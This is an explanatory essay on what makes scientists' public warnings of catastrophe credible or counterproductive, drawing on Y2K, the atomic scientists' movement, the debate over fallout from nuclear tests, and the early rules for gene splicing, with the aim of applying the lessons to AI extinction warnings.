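# When scientists publicly warn of catastrophe: what makes the warnings credible, what makes them backfire, and what this means for AI extinction warnings

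## What counts as a successful warning, and how can past warnings be compared?

A catastrophe warning is a public statement by scientists that something may cause very large, possibly irreversible harm. Modern warnings of this kind began with the atomic bomb in the 1940s. Since then scientists have warned the public of radioactive fallout, engineered microbes, the loss of the ozone layer, famine, climate change and epidemics. Since 2023 some AI researchers and the heads of some AI companies have issued AI extinction warnings, which are public statements that advanced AI could kill all or nearly all people.

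Governments responded to some older warnings with treaties and did not act on others, and speaking out damaged some scientists' reputations. These cases are the obvious place to study what makes people believe a warning, dismiss it or act on it, but comparing them requires a clear definition of a successful warning.

People may call a warning a success because it was true, because the public believed it, because the evidence of its time justified belief, or because somebody acted on it. A warning can easily meet some of these standards and fail others. For example, a scientist can have excellent grounds for a warning that turns out wrong, a crank can be right by luck, and an audience can believe a well-founded warning and do nothing. Credibility is how far an audience believes a source, so researchers can measure it with a survey without knowing whether the source deserves belief. Action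 takes the form of policy uptake, meaning a law, treaty, rule, budget or official commitment that one can trace at least partly to the warning.

Truth is the hardest of the four to establish. Most catastrophe warnings are conditional (if nothing changes, this will happen), and many also give only a probability. If a scientist gives a ten per cent chance of disaster and no disaster comes, that is the outcome the scientist thought most likely. It is usually more practical to ask whether a warning deserved belief when scientists gave it, since we can judge that at least roughly from the evidence available then. A warning fully succeeds when it deserved belief, was believed, and led to steps that reduced the danger without unreasonable expense or harm. Getting a policy adopted is not enough, because the policy may be a bad one.

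A warning backfires when it has the opposite of its intended effect, which is different from failing because nobody notices it. The audience may disbelieve the message, perhaps after an exaggeration charge, the public accusation that a warning overstates the danger. Losing trust in the scientists themselves is worse, because people may then distrust whatever those scientists say next. Repetition can cause fatigue, so that people who accept the warning start to ignore it. Those with something to lose may mount a counter-campaign. *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks*, from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), gives the example of the fossil fuel industry's attempts to downplay global warming. A warning can also lead to bad policy, which, unlike the other backfires, happens only when the warning has persuaded somebody.

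### The year-2000 bug and the prevention paradox

People still disagree about whether the warning about the year-2000 computer bug, or Y2K, succeeded or backfired. Since the 1960s, programmers had written years with two digits to save expensive storage, and a program that reads 00 as 1900 goes wrong whenever it compares dates before 2000 with later ones. Computing experts in academia and industry raised the alarm, fearing that very many systems would fail at the same moment. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, put American spending on repairs at about $100 billion. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, gave a worldwide figure of $300 billion to $500 billion, but called that range poorly evidenced.

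Very little went wrong on the night. Slot machines stopped at a Delaware race track, and the Pentagon couldn't process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours because of a botched repair. The worst documented harm came to light later. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reports that software at a Sheffield hospital miscalculated mothers' ages and produced 150 wrong prenatal test results. Four of the women gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome after the hospital had told them they were at low risk.

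Many people concluded that the Y2K warnings had been a hoax. This is an example of the prevention paradox, in which a warning can look mistaken afterwards because people heeded it and prevented the harm. Thomas, who had led Y2K work for the consultancy Deloitte & Touche and so had some stake in how it was judged, lists faults that engineers caught in time. The most persuasive come from tests on unrepaired systems, which are about the closest anyone can get to seeing what would have happened without the repairs. In 1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. Chrysler did the same with the clocks at an assembly plant, and the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving.

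The economist John Quiggin called the Y2K danger overblown both before and after the date. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) points out that places that made few repairs escaped catastrophe, though they should have suffered one if repairs had prevented it elsewhere. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and a British task force advised travellers to avoid the country over the new year, but Italy was fine, as were the schools and small businesses that had done nothing. The Senate committee said it was somewhat surprised by how smoothly things had gone abroad. It suggested that latecomers had borrowed tools and experience from those who started early, and that more work had been done in the last two months of 1999 than anyone realised.

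Italy is weaker evidence than Quiggin's argument needs, because it still spent a substantial amount. Figures that Thomas reproduces put its 1999 spending at about $97 per telephone line, half the US figure of $195. The small businesses are stronger evidence for it. The forecasts for embedded chips, the ones built into lifts and factory equipment, were also plainly wrong. Experts had projected that 2 to 3 per cent would fail, but by late 1999 testing pointed to 0.001 per cent. Most likely, the threat to old business software was real, but the warnings about almost everything else were false alarms, meaning that the harm would not have come even if nobody had acted.

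Part of the disagreement is about timing. The Senate committee defended the spending by citing testimony and research from 1998 and early 1999. Quiggin holds that the evidence against a crisis was decisive by the middle of 1999, when many organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year without serious trouble. They could both be right, in which case the warning deserved belief at first and less of it later, while the spending continued. Quiggin also explains why few officials had reason to stop. Anyone who argued for waiting and fixing faults as they appeared risked being blamed for a failure, whereas anyone who argued for checking everything could credit the checks if nothing went wrong. The paradox can therefore hide false alarms as well as make sound warnings look foolish. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin observed in *Y2K* that hardly anyone had changed their mind, and that there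 was no serious evaluation that might have persuaded them to.

### How a claim gathers belief

Public belief is a poor guide to whether a warning is sound. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) gives the standard explanation. People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily an example comes to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. An availability cascade starts when a striking event gets people talking about a danger. The talk makes the danger easier to recall, so it seems more plausible, and people talk about it more.

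People join a cascade for two reasons. Those who know little about a subject reasonably adopt the views of people who seem to know more. Others, whatever they privately think, go along with what looks like the accepted opinion because they want approval or fear censure. Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for activists, companies and officials who understand this and try to start a cascade.

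The mechanism works whether or not the claim is true. Kuran and Sunstein say that such campaigns often do good by overcoming public apathy about a neglected problem, but that they sometimes leave behind widespread error and wasteful or harmful laws. Their examples of cascades include McCarthyism and the struggle for black civil rights. A long list of people who endorse a warning is therefore weaker evidence than it seems if most of them took the view from one another, and the number who had evidence of their own matters more.

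People can also support a sound claim with a bad argument. During the American heatwave and drought of 1988, news coverage tied the weather to the greenhouse effect, a link that one season's weather could not establish. The climatologist Stephen Schneider had argued for years that the greenhouse effect was a serious danger. But Schneider (1988) wrote in *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988* that the connection "took on a growing credibility simply from its repeated assertion". He feared that if the next summer turned out cold and wet, climate scientists would lose public interest and some of their credibility.

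### Schneider's bind and Pielke's roles

Schneider called the difficulty behind this the "double ethical bind". Scientists owe the public the truth with all its caveats, but they also want to prevent harm. That means reaching a large audience, and a twenty-second television spot has no room for caveats. Most famously, he told *Discover* magazine in 1989 that to win public support, scientists have to "offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements" and say little about their doubts. Critics have quoted that passage ever since as a confession. But he went on to say that the bind "cannot be solved by any formula", that each scientist must decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest", and that he hoped "that means being both".

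Schneider replied in an American Physical Society newsletter that his critics almost always left out that last line and the phrase "double ethical bind". One of them, the economist Julian Simon, had also attributed to him the words "Scientists should consider stretching the truth", which he never said. Simon told the editor about the mistake after the issue had gone to print.

Schneider's complaint is fair, and the full passage reads much more like a description of what the media demand than like advice to mislead. But a balance between effectiveness and honesty implies that one may have to give way to the other, and in the 1988 editorial he had asked for metaphors that "do not do too much damage" to the science, which allows for a little damage. His favourite metaphor was loaded dice. Greenhouse gases replace some of the cold faces on the climate's dice with warm ones, so no single hot summer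 proves anything, although the odds have changed. He also recommended that scientists back up their short statements with longer ones, from editorials to books, where a reader could find the caveats.

Schneider urged scientists to tell their audiences that "what can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific questions, while "what to do" is a choice about values. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, built a whole scheme around that boundary. Pielke (2007), in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the closing chapter of his book *The Honest Broker*, argues that scientists choose how to engage with politics and should choose knowingly. A later series by Pielke under the same title defines the four roles open to them:

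- The pure scientist does research and has no wish to engage with policy at all. Pielke doubts that many such people exist.
- The science arbiter answers factual questions that decision-makers put, as expert advisory committees do.
- The issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to a single preferred policy.
- The honest broker sets out the options, and sometimes adds new ones, and leaves the choice to others. Pielke compares this to a travel website.

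Pielke considers open advocacy noble and necessary in a democracy, but he objects to "stealth issue advocacy", in which a scientist pushes a policy while claiming only to report the facts. Not everyone accepts his scheme. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, published by the Society for Social Studies of Science, takes up the political scientist Charles Lindblom's view that all analysis serves some constituency. On this view, the better ideal is a "thoughtful partisan" who admits this and still helps with the common problem.

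Catastrophe warnings don't fit neatly into the four roles. A scientist who announces a danger that no official has asked about does more than an arbiter, yet may have no policy to recommend. Pielke acknowledges that the right role depends on the situation, and that an approaching tornado calls for a different one than a debate on abortion law. When a tornado is coming, everyone wants the same thing, and "take shelter" hardly counts as advocacy. Much of the argument over any catastrophe warning is about whether such a danger exists.

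### Six points of comparison

To set one warning beside another, one needs the same facts about each:

1. The state of the evidence when scientists spoke, as distinct from what anyone learned later.
2. How they stated the uncertainty: as a probability, a range or a worst case, or not at all.
3. Who spoke, and what they stood to gain or lose. Y2K consultants made money from the alarm. An insider warning, one from people who build or have built the thing they warn about, may cost the speaker a career or may help to sell the product.
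4. What remedy they asked for, if any. "Repair the code by December 1999" was a request that a company board could carry out.
5. Who opposed the warning, and with what resources.
6. What policy followed, and whether it was the policy the scientists had wanted.

Even with all six, the comparison supports only limited conclusions. Perhaps a dozen cases are well documented, and they are well documented because they became famous. Warnings that fizzled out, or that officials dealt with quietly, have mostly been forgotten, and they might show a different pattern. Outcomes also have many causes. Nuclear arsenals were cut after the nuclear winter warning of 1983, but the end of the Cold War could also help explain the cuts. A handful of histories is enough to refute a claim that warnings always or never work, and to suggest mechanisms for experiments to test, but not to estimate the odds that the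 next warning will succeed.

Baum, de Neufville and colleagues (2022) made an earlier attempt to draw on such histories for AI in *Lessons for artificial intelligence from other global risks*, which compares AI with biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroid impacts. According to a summary by their institute, GCRI, the extreme severity of a risk may not be enough to make people act. Incentives and cultural outlook affect how people see a risk, perhaps most strongly when its size is uncertain. Efforts to reduce a risk often depend on support from people who would lose from them, and wider social and political conditions shape both the risk and the response. The asteroid case is the encouraging one, because policymakers came to take the danger seriously despite its high "giggle factor".

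Baum and colleagues were comparing risks and discussed warnings only as part of each case. Their conclusions therefore mostly concern the third and fifth points in the list, the interests of those who speak and of those who resist. They don't settle how much the outcome depends on the warning itself, including what the scientists knew, how they said it, and what they asked people to do.

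## Did the scientists who built the atomic bomb change policy by warning about it?

The scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, were the first large group to warn of catastrophe as insiders, as some AI researchers have done since 2023. During the war they gave their warnings in private and persuaded almost no one with power over policy. After the war they spoke in public and helped to pass a law on who would run atomic energy in the United States, but they failed to secure international control, which mattered more to them. Scientists had their greatest success later, when they warned about radioactive fallout, but by then many of those giving the warning had never worked on the bomb.

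### Private warnings in 1944 and 1945

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Roosevelt and Churchill and urged them to talk to the Soviet Union about the bomb, hoping to prevent a postwar arms race. Churchill responded that Bohr "ought to be confined" or at least made to see how close he was to "mortal crimes" (Mian, Prager and von Hippel, 2021).

The following June, a committee of seven at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, made a similar case in writing. *The Franck Report* (1945) predicted that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, because scientists elsewhere already knew the basic physics. The committee expected an arms race to begin "not later than the morning after" the first demonstration of a bomb. It thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw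 level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

The committee's predictions about technology and public opinion were less accurate. It expected a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT to take ten years, but the bomb dropped on Nagasaki two months later was about that powerful. It was also certain that Americans, once they understood the weapon, would support every attempt to make its use impossible, but in a Gallup poll that August, 85 per cent approved of the bombings.

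The committee argued against a surprise attack on Japan whether or not international control of the bomb was achievable. If it was, the attack would make other countries distrust the United States when it proposed such control. If it was not, using the bomb early would start the arms race sooner, and the United States would lose time it could have used to extend its lead. The committee preferred to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. An international board could then ration uranium ore or keep accounts of every pound mined.

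Franck tried to deliver the report to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), officials falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, and Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago work, attached a covering note criticizing the report. Nobody knows whether Stimson read the report.

Compton also belonged to the four-man scientific panel advising the Interim Committee, Stimson's group on atomic policy. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), the panel answered that it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". It also recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before it was used and inviting their suggestions. On 21 June, the Interim Committee agreed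 with the panel about military use. On informing the Soviet Union, OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, records only a recommendation that Truman mention the new weapon at the Potsdam conference.

Both groups of scientists disclaimed any authority on politics and then gave political advice, so officials could choose between two sets of insiders who knew the physics equally well. The more senior group endorsed what the Interim Committee had already decided on 1 June. The two groups disagreed about whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender and whether using the bomb would help or hurt the chances of a lasting peace, but they disagreed little about the technical forecast.

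A month later, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to bypass the committee by appealing to Truman. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), which had 69 co-signers, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. The petition went through official channels and did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima. Two later government lists sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and noted when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the documents, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate.

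### A law, a fear campaign and a clock

In October 1945 Truman backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have given a commission sweeping powers over atomic research. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge objected that the bill would keep research under military control in peacetime. They particularly disliked its penalties of ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine for security violations. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence found the bill acceptable, so the insiders had split again. This time the dissenters could go to Congress and the newspapers. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that a House committee "flooded with scientists' protests" had begun to overhaul the bill, and Senator Arthur Vandenberg held it up in the Senate.

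Congress passed a different law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put five civilians in charge of a new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). This was the early movement's clearest influence on policy, although the scientists got less than they wanted. The act gave the armed forces a formal liaison committee and allowed the death penalty for the worst breaches of secrecy, which was harsher than anything the scientists had objected to in the earlier bill. The historian Paul Boyer writes in *Fallout* (1998) that the act created only "the appearance of civilian control". Within ten years the AEC was testing hydrogen bombs in the Pacific and telling the public not to worry about them.

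The larger aim was international control. According to *A peril and a hope* (Smith, 1965), a history of the movement, the scientists argued that there could be no monopoly on the bomb and no effective defence against it, and that an arms race would probably destroy civilisation. They set out to frighten people to get their attention. The chemist Harold Urey opened a magazine article in January 1946 with "I write this to frighten you." The office manager of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago advised a speaker to "Scare them a little" and add some science. Bohr disliked the approach, as did David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, who called fear "an unreliable ally".

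Talks at the United Nations deadlocked, and the movement had lost most of its influence by 1950. That January, a few months after the first Soviet test, Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb, and the public overwhelmingly supported him. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report and edited the movement's journal, concluded in 1951 that the campaign had backfired. He wrote that scientists had "frightened many into abject fear or blind hatred". In his view, Americans had learned how terrible the bomb was without learning that negotiation was the way out, so they wanted more bombs.

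Boyer goes further and traces the arms race partly to the terror that scientists had cultivated. Smithsonian Magazine's *Atomic Energy Campaign* (2023) argues nearly the opposite, that scientists helped let the arms race begin by not fully supporting a publicity campaign that was their best hope of moving Truman. Both accounts give a lot of weight to American opinion. But Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, before the campaign had properly started, and American publicity was unlikely to make him accept foreign inspectors. Rabinowitch makes a narrower and more convincing point, that frightened citizens could ask their senators to block the May-Johnson bill, but international control needed the consent of the Soviet government, which American voters could not influence.

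Rabinowitch's journal, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, continued after the campaign ended. Veterans of the project had founded it in 1945 to warn the public about nuclear weapons. In 1947 the artist Martyl Langsdorf put a clock on its cover, set at seven minutes to midnight because that looked right to her. After the Soviet atomic test, the editors moved the clock to three minutes to midnight, and after the first hydrogen bombs, to two. The clock is easy to understand and almost impossible to refute, because it gives neither a probability nor a date.

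The philosopher Bertrand Russell was more careful about uncertainty in the manifesto he issued in July 1955. Albert Einstein had signed it just before his death, and nine others signed it too. The manifesto warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, but admitted that nobody knew how far lethal fallout would spread. It asked governments to renounce war, which no government was about to do. Its practical result was the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met privately from 1957.

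### One estimate of fallout, two messages

Fallout, the radioactive material that drops back to earth after a nuclear explosion, let scientists warn about a harm that was already happening. On 1 March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini contaminated Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In *Edward Lewis and Radioactive Fallout*, Caron (2003) writes that the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant was angry when the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission declared the radiation from testing "far below the levels which could be harmful in any way". Experiments on plants and animals had shown that mutations increased in proportion to the dose and that there was almost certainly no safe level. Sturtevant said so publicly, but he did not call for a halt to testing and conceded that the gains might be worth the risk. Caron thinks this made it hard to dismiss him as politically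 motivated.

Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who had declined to join the Manhattan Project, called for a halt to nuclear testing. In January 1958 he gave the United Nations a petition signed by about 9,000 scientists from 43 countries. The total later reached 11,021, from 49 countries. Most of the signers were not specialists in radiation, so the number of signatures was a better measure of how strongly scientists felt than of independent evidence. Pauling's main opponent was Edward Teller, an insider who had worked on the first atomic bombs and then on the hydrogen bomb, and who offered reassurance about testing.

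The two men started from nearly the same numbers. In 1957 Pauling used work by the geneticist Edward Lewis to estimate the leukaemia deaths from tests amounting to 50 megatons of fission. (A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT.) By this estimate, each person's lifetime risk rose by about 5 in a million, which meant 12,500 deaths in a world of 2.5 billion people. Pauling rounded this to 10,000, or 200 per megaton.

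Teller and his colleague Albert Latter also estimated about 200 cases per megaton, counting bone cancer as well as leukaemia, which made 10,000 for the 50 megatons already exploded. They added that the true figure might be several times higher, or zero. They compared the 10,000 with the 6 million people who would die of the same diseases over the next thirty years anyway. The increase, a sixth of one per cent, was far too small to detect statistically.

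They made the same kind of comparison with doses. Fallout gave bones about 0.003 roentgens (the unit of radiation exposure then in use) a year, while natural sources gave about 0.15, or fifty times as much. Moving from sea level to Denver added 0.015 a year from cosmic rays, five times the dose from fallout. Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders* also reports Teller and Latter's claim that a luminous wristwatch dial could expose its wearer to far more radiation than fallout did.

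In *Comments on the article "The Fallout Scare"* (1962), about a magazine piece by Teller, Pauling treated the dose of 0.003 roentgens a year as compatible with his own figures but objected to the words "dangerous" and "insignificant". He answered the Denver comparison by saying that natural radiation does harm too. About 4 million babies a year were born with gross defects, and geneticists attributed some 5 per cent of these, or 200,000, to natural radiation. Testing at 10 megatons of fission a year would eventually add a tenth to the natural dose. By those percentages, it would add about 20,000 children with gross defects a year, although the typescript gives 100,000.

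Teller and Latter themselves estimated that a lifetime of fallout at the then-current level would shorten a person's life by one or two days, about as much as being an ounce overweight. By the same multiplication, if everyone on earth had received that dose, the total loss would have been between 7 and 14 million years of life.

Teller's comparison is the right one for a person deciding whether to worry about their own health, but a government deciding whether to explode another bomb needs Pauling's total. People outside the nuclear powers also hadn't chosen to be exposed to fallout, as people choose to live in Denver. Teller also drifted from saying the harm was too small to detect towards saying there was none, which doesn't follow. Pauling's totals depended on the assumption that harm stays proportional to dose even at very low doses. Regulators still make that assumption, but nobody has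 been able to confirm it directly at doses so low.

Pauling's totals also depended on how far ahead he counted. In the spring of 1958 he added the effects of carbon-14, which stays radioactive for thousands of years. This raised his estimate for a year of heavy testing from about 15,000 seriously defective children to well over 200,000, largely because he counted births over many thousands of years and assumed there would be five times as many each year as at present.

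Pauling was not always careful with these numbers in public. In a televised debate with Teller in February 1958, he said that a year of testing at the current rate would affect 15,000 children, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *The Pauling-Teller Debate*. By November, he was saying that ordering a single large test meant sacrificing "the lives of 15,000 unborn children" (Pauling 1958, *Dr. Linus Pauling, November 16, 1958*).

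In the debate, Teller said that nobody had proved the damage with decent statistics, and he spent much of his time on Soviet tyranny and the loss of freedom in his native Hungary. Issues in Science and Technology judges that he came across better than Pauling, who cited figures, though nobody seems to have measured what viewers thought. Teller's position on testing did not really depend on the fallout estimate. He believed that stopping the tests would hand the world to the Soviet Union, so he could have accepted Pauling's entire estimate of deaths and still wanted to continue.

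### Baby teeth and the test ban

In St. Louis, a committee of scientists and other citizens found a way to show that fallout was getting into children's bodies without arguing about deaths. Strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, behaves chemically like calcium. It passes from grass to cows to milk, and a growing child's body builds it into bones and teeth. A baby tooth forms around the time of birth and falls out about six or more years later, so the strontium-90 in it shows how much the child absorbed early in life. From December 1958, the Baby Tooth Survey, led by the physician Louise Reiss, asked parents to send in their children's teeth with details such as date and place of birth, and gave each child a badge in return. The survey eventually collected about 300,000 teeth.

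Reiss published the first results in *Science* in November 1961, showing that strontium-90 had risen steadily in the teeth of children born during the early 1950s. Later analysis found about fifty times as much in children born in 1963 as in those born before large-scale testing. Children born in 1963 did not begin to lose their teeth until about 1969, so that figure can't have contributed to the 1963 test ban, although people often cite it as an explanation. The earlier results could have contributed, and so could the experience of posting a child's tooth to a laboratory. The survey was difficult to accuse of exaggeration because it measured exposure without claiming to show how much harm the exposure did.

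The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 committed the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. Boyer argues that public fear of fallout, which scientists had raised and activists had organised, played "a crucial role" in creating the political pressure for the treaty. In *Resisting the Bomb*, Lawrence Wittner, the leading historian of the movement against nuclear weapons, also gives that fear much of the credit. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* counts limits on testing as one of the two best examples of scientists' influence after their failures in 1945.

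There were other reasons for a treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders, and Kennedy wanted to slow the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. But his television address on the treaty is good evidence that the fallout warnings had reached him. He conceded Teller's point that the number of children with leukaemia or bone cancer might seem statistically small beside natural hazards, but he sided with Pauling, saying that "it is not a statistical issue" and that the loss of even one life should concern everyone.

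The treaty addressed fallout much better than it addressed the arms race, which scientists had warned about earlier. It left underground testing legal, and Kennedy reassured his generals by promising them a vigorous programme of it. The United States conducted more tests after 1963 than before. Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* describes the euphoria that greeted the treaty, which people saw as the first step towards ending the nuclear danger. Public concern then faded while the arsenals remained. Scientists and activists had won over many people by warning that fallout was contaminating milk and children's bones, and that argument no longer applied once testing moved underground.

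### What the scientists paid

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, was the most prominent insider to suffer. In 1949 he had led the AEC's advisers in recommending against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In July 1953 he made a related argument publicly in *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He wrote that America's twenty-thousandth bomb would not "in any deep strategic sense" offset the Soviet Union's two-thousandth. That December the AEC suspended his security clearance, and after a hearing in the spring of 1954 it revoked the clearance permanently. The charges covered his communist associations before and during the war and his advice on the hydrogen bomb. Some of his answers about those associations had been untruthful. Teller testified that he would prefer to see the country's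 vital interests in other hands.

Pauling had no clearance to lose, but the State Department refused him a passport in 1952, which kept him from a scientific meeting in London. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee summoned him and demanded the names of the people who had collected signatures for his petition. He refused, risking prison for contempt, and the senators eventually dropped the matter. Milder critics of testing also had trouble. In 1955 the AEC kept Hermann Muller, who had won a Nobel Prize for showing that X-rays cause mutations, from presenting a paper at a United Nations conference on atomic energy. Its stated reason was that the paper mentioned Hiroshima. Muller sat in the audience, and the other delegates gave him a standing ovation.

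The attacks on Pauling gave some people a reason not to listen. In *Fallout Fallout*, a letter to *Time*, McDowell wrote that he would rather trust Teller, and that Pauling had leaned to the left for so long that he could no longer tell right from wrong. A Marxist magazine published Pauling's *Fallout* (1960), the text of a speech at Carnegie Hall, and its editor remarked that no other American publication had been willing to print it. Being published there must have confirmed the suspicions of readers like McDowell.

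Even so, the warning about fallout stayed credible after Pauling's reputation was damaged, probably because Sturtevant, Lewis and the St. Louis committee gave the public much the same information and were harder to portray as radicals. Oppenheimer's influence, by contrast, came from his position inside the government, which the AEC could end with one decision. Officials continued to get scientific advice about weapons, but one fewer sceptic was giving it.

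The pressure also changed what scientists were willing to say. Paul Rubinson argues in *Redefining Science* that the government dismissed moral objections to nuclear weapons as emotional and therefore unscientific, and that many scientists responded by making only technical arguments for arms control. That made them acceptable as advisers, but it meant setting aside the moral case that Szilard had put to Truman in 1945.

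## Why did the warnings about gene splicing and the ozone layer lead to rules?

In the summer of 1974, two small groups of scientists issued warnings that led to rules within four years, faster than the atomic scientists had achieved anything on the arms race. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gas in spray cans would destroy part of the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked biologists everywhere to stop certain gene-splicing experiments. Neither group could name anyone who had been harmed. Gene splicing proved far safer than Berg's group feared, while the ozone layer suffered more than the official forecasts of the early 1980s suggested. So the accuracy of the warnings can't explain why both led to rules.

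### The Berg letter

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA, joins DNA from different organisms. Certain enzymes cut DNA at particular points and leave "sticky" ends, which attach to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. Researchers can splice a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of bacterial DNA, and put the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the gene every time it divides. Researchers mostly used *Escherichia coli*, a species that lives in the human gut.

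The first objection came from inside the field. In 1971 Berg's laboratory at Stanford was planning to combine bacterial DNA with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. One of his students mentioned at a workshop that the result might be put into *E. coli*, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist teaching at the workshop, telephoned Berg to protest. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition" (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed putting the DNA into *E. coli*.

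By 1973 Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer in San Francisco had made the method much easier. Strangers began calling Berg for materials, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history of the affair. He asked them whether they had considered the dangers of what they planned, and they usually hadn't.

In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a one-page letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking researchers worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signers asked only that researchers think carefully before putting ordinary animal DNA into bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes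 of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, to set up a committee and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

The signers admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and they accepted that a delay would hold up worthwhile research and might end some of it. Much of that research was their own. Boyer and Cohen both signed, as did David Baltimore, who set aside his plans to use the technique on polio. This made the letter more credible, because scientists who did not mean what they said would have been less willing to hold up their own work. Many biologists disliked the request, but *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that everyone complied. The 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development won less compliance.

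### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. Berg chose the guests, and sixteen journalists could attend if they published nothing until the meeting ended. Fredrickson, who headed the NIH when it issued its guidelines, describes days of technical talks and rising tempers. One panel proposed a long classification of risks. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in intestinal infections, asked which of its members had experience with epidemic germs, and they sheepishly admitted they had very little. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the letter but now wanted to end the pause without detailed restrictions. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months.

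On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained negligence and strict liability, and one of them suggested that the secretary of labor might get the final say over the rules. "They put the fear of God into the audience," Berg recalled. The organisers worked through the night on a statement and presented it in the morning, with a noon deadline. Only four or five people voted against it, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen protested that he could not support a text without seeing the wording.

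The main principle of *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) was that the effectiveness of the containment should match the estimated risk. The statement set out four levels of containment. At the lowest, researchers wore lab coats and did not eat or smoke at work. The second level banned sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth, which was still common practice. Moderate-risk work required gloves, filters and low air pressure in the room, so that air flowed inwards. High-risk work required air locks and a shower on the way out.

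The organisers also wanted researchers to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, an idea that Sydney Brenner had promoted at the meeting. They expected this to make experiments safer by "many orders of magnitude". A few experiments remained off limits, including those using DNA from the most dangerous germs or genes for toxins.

The scientists who warned about gene splicing described their risk estimates as intuitive and provisional, and said the hazards might prove "less serious and/or less probable than we now suspect". They asked for yearly meetings to reassess the risks. A sceptic could accept strict rules on those terms, expecting the rules to be relaxed later.

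The NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the conference closed, and the agency issued full guidelines in June 1976. These combined four levels of physical containment with three of biological containment. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the middle biological level required a bacterial strain in which only one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines bound only researchers funded by the NIH, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies chose to comply, according to Johnson's (1982) briefing for Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*.

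### The fight in Cambridge

After the scientists had settled the question among themselves, people outside the field reopened it. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for moderately hazardous gene splicing. On 23 June 1976, the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing before an overflowing crowd. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had long feuded with Harvard and warned of a creation that might destroy its creator. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, one residents' group claimed that a laboratory accident could be worse than a nuclear one because death would be slower.

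In July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium, which it later extended by three months. It covered only work that needed the two higher levels of physical containment. Science for the People, an activist group that included scientists, complained in *Current Opinion* (1976) that experiments at the lower levels could continue even though no one had measured whether they were safer. The group wanted a national halt to all splicing between species that do not exchange genes naturally.

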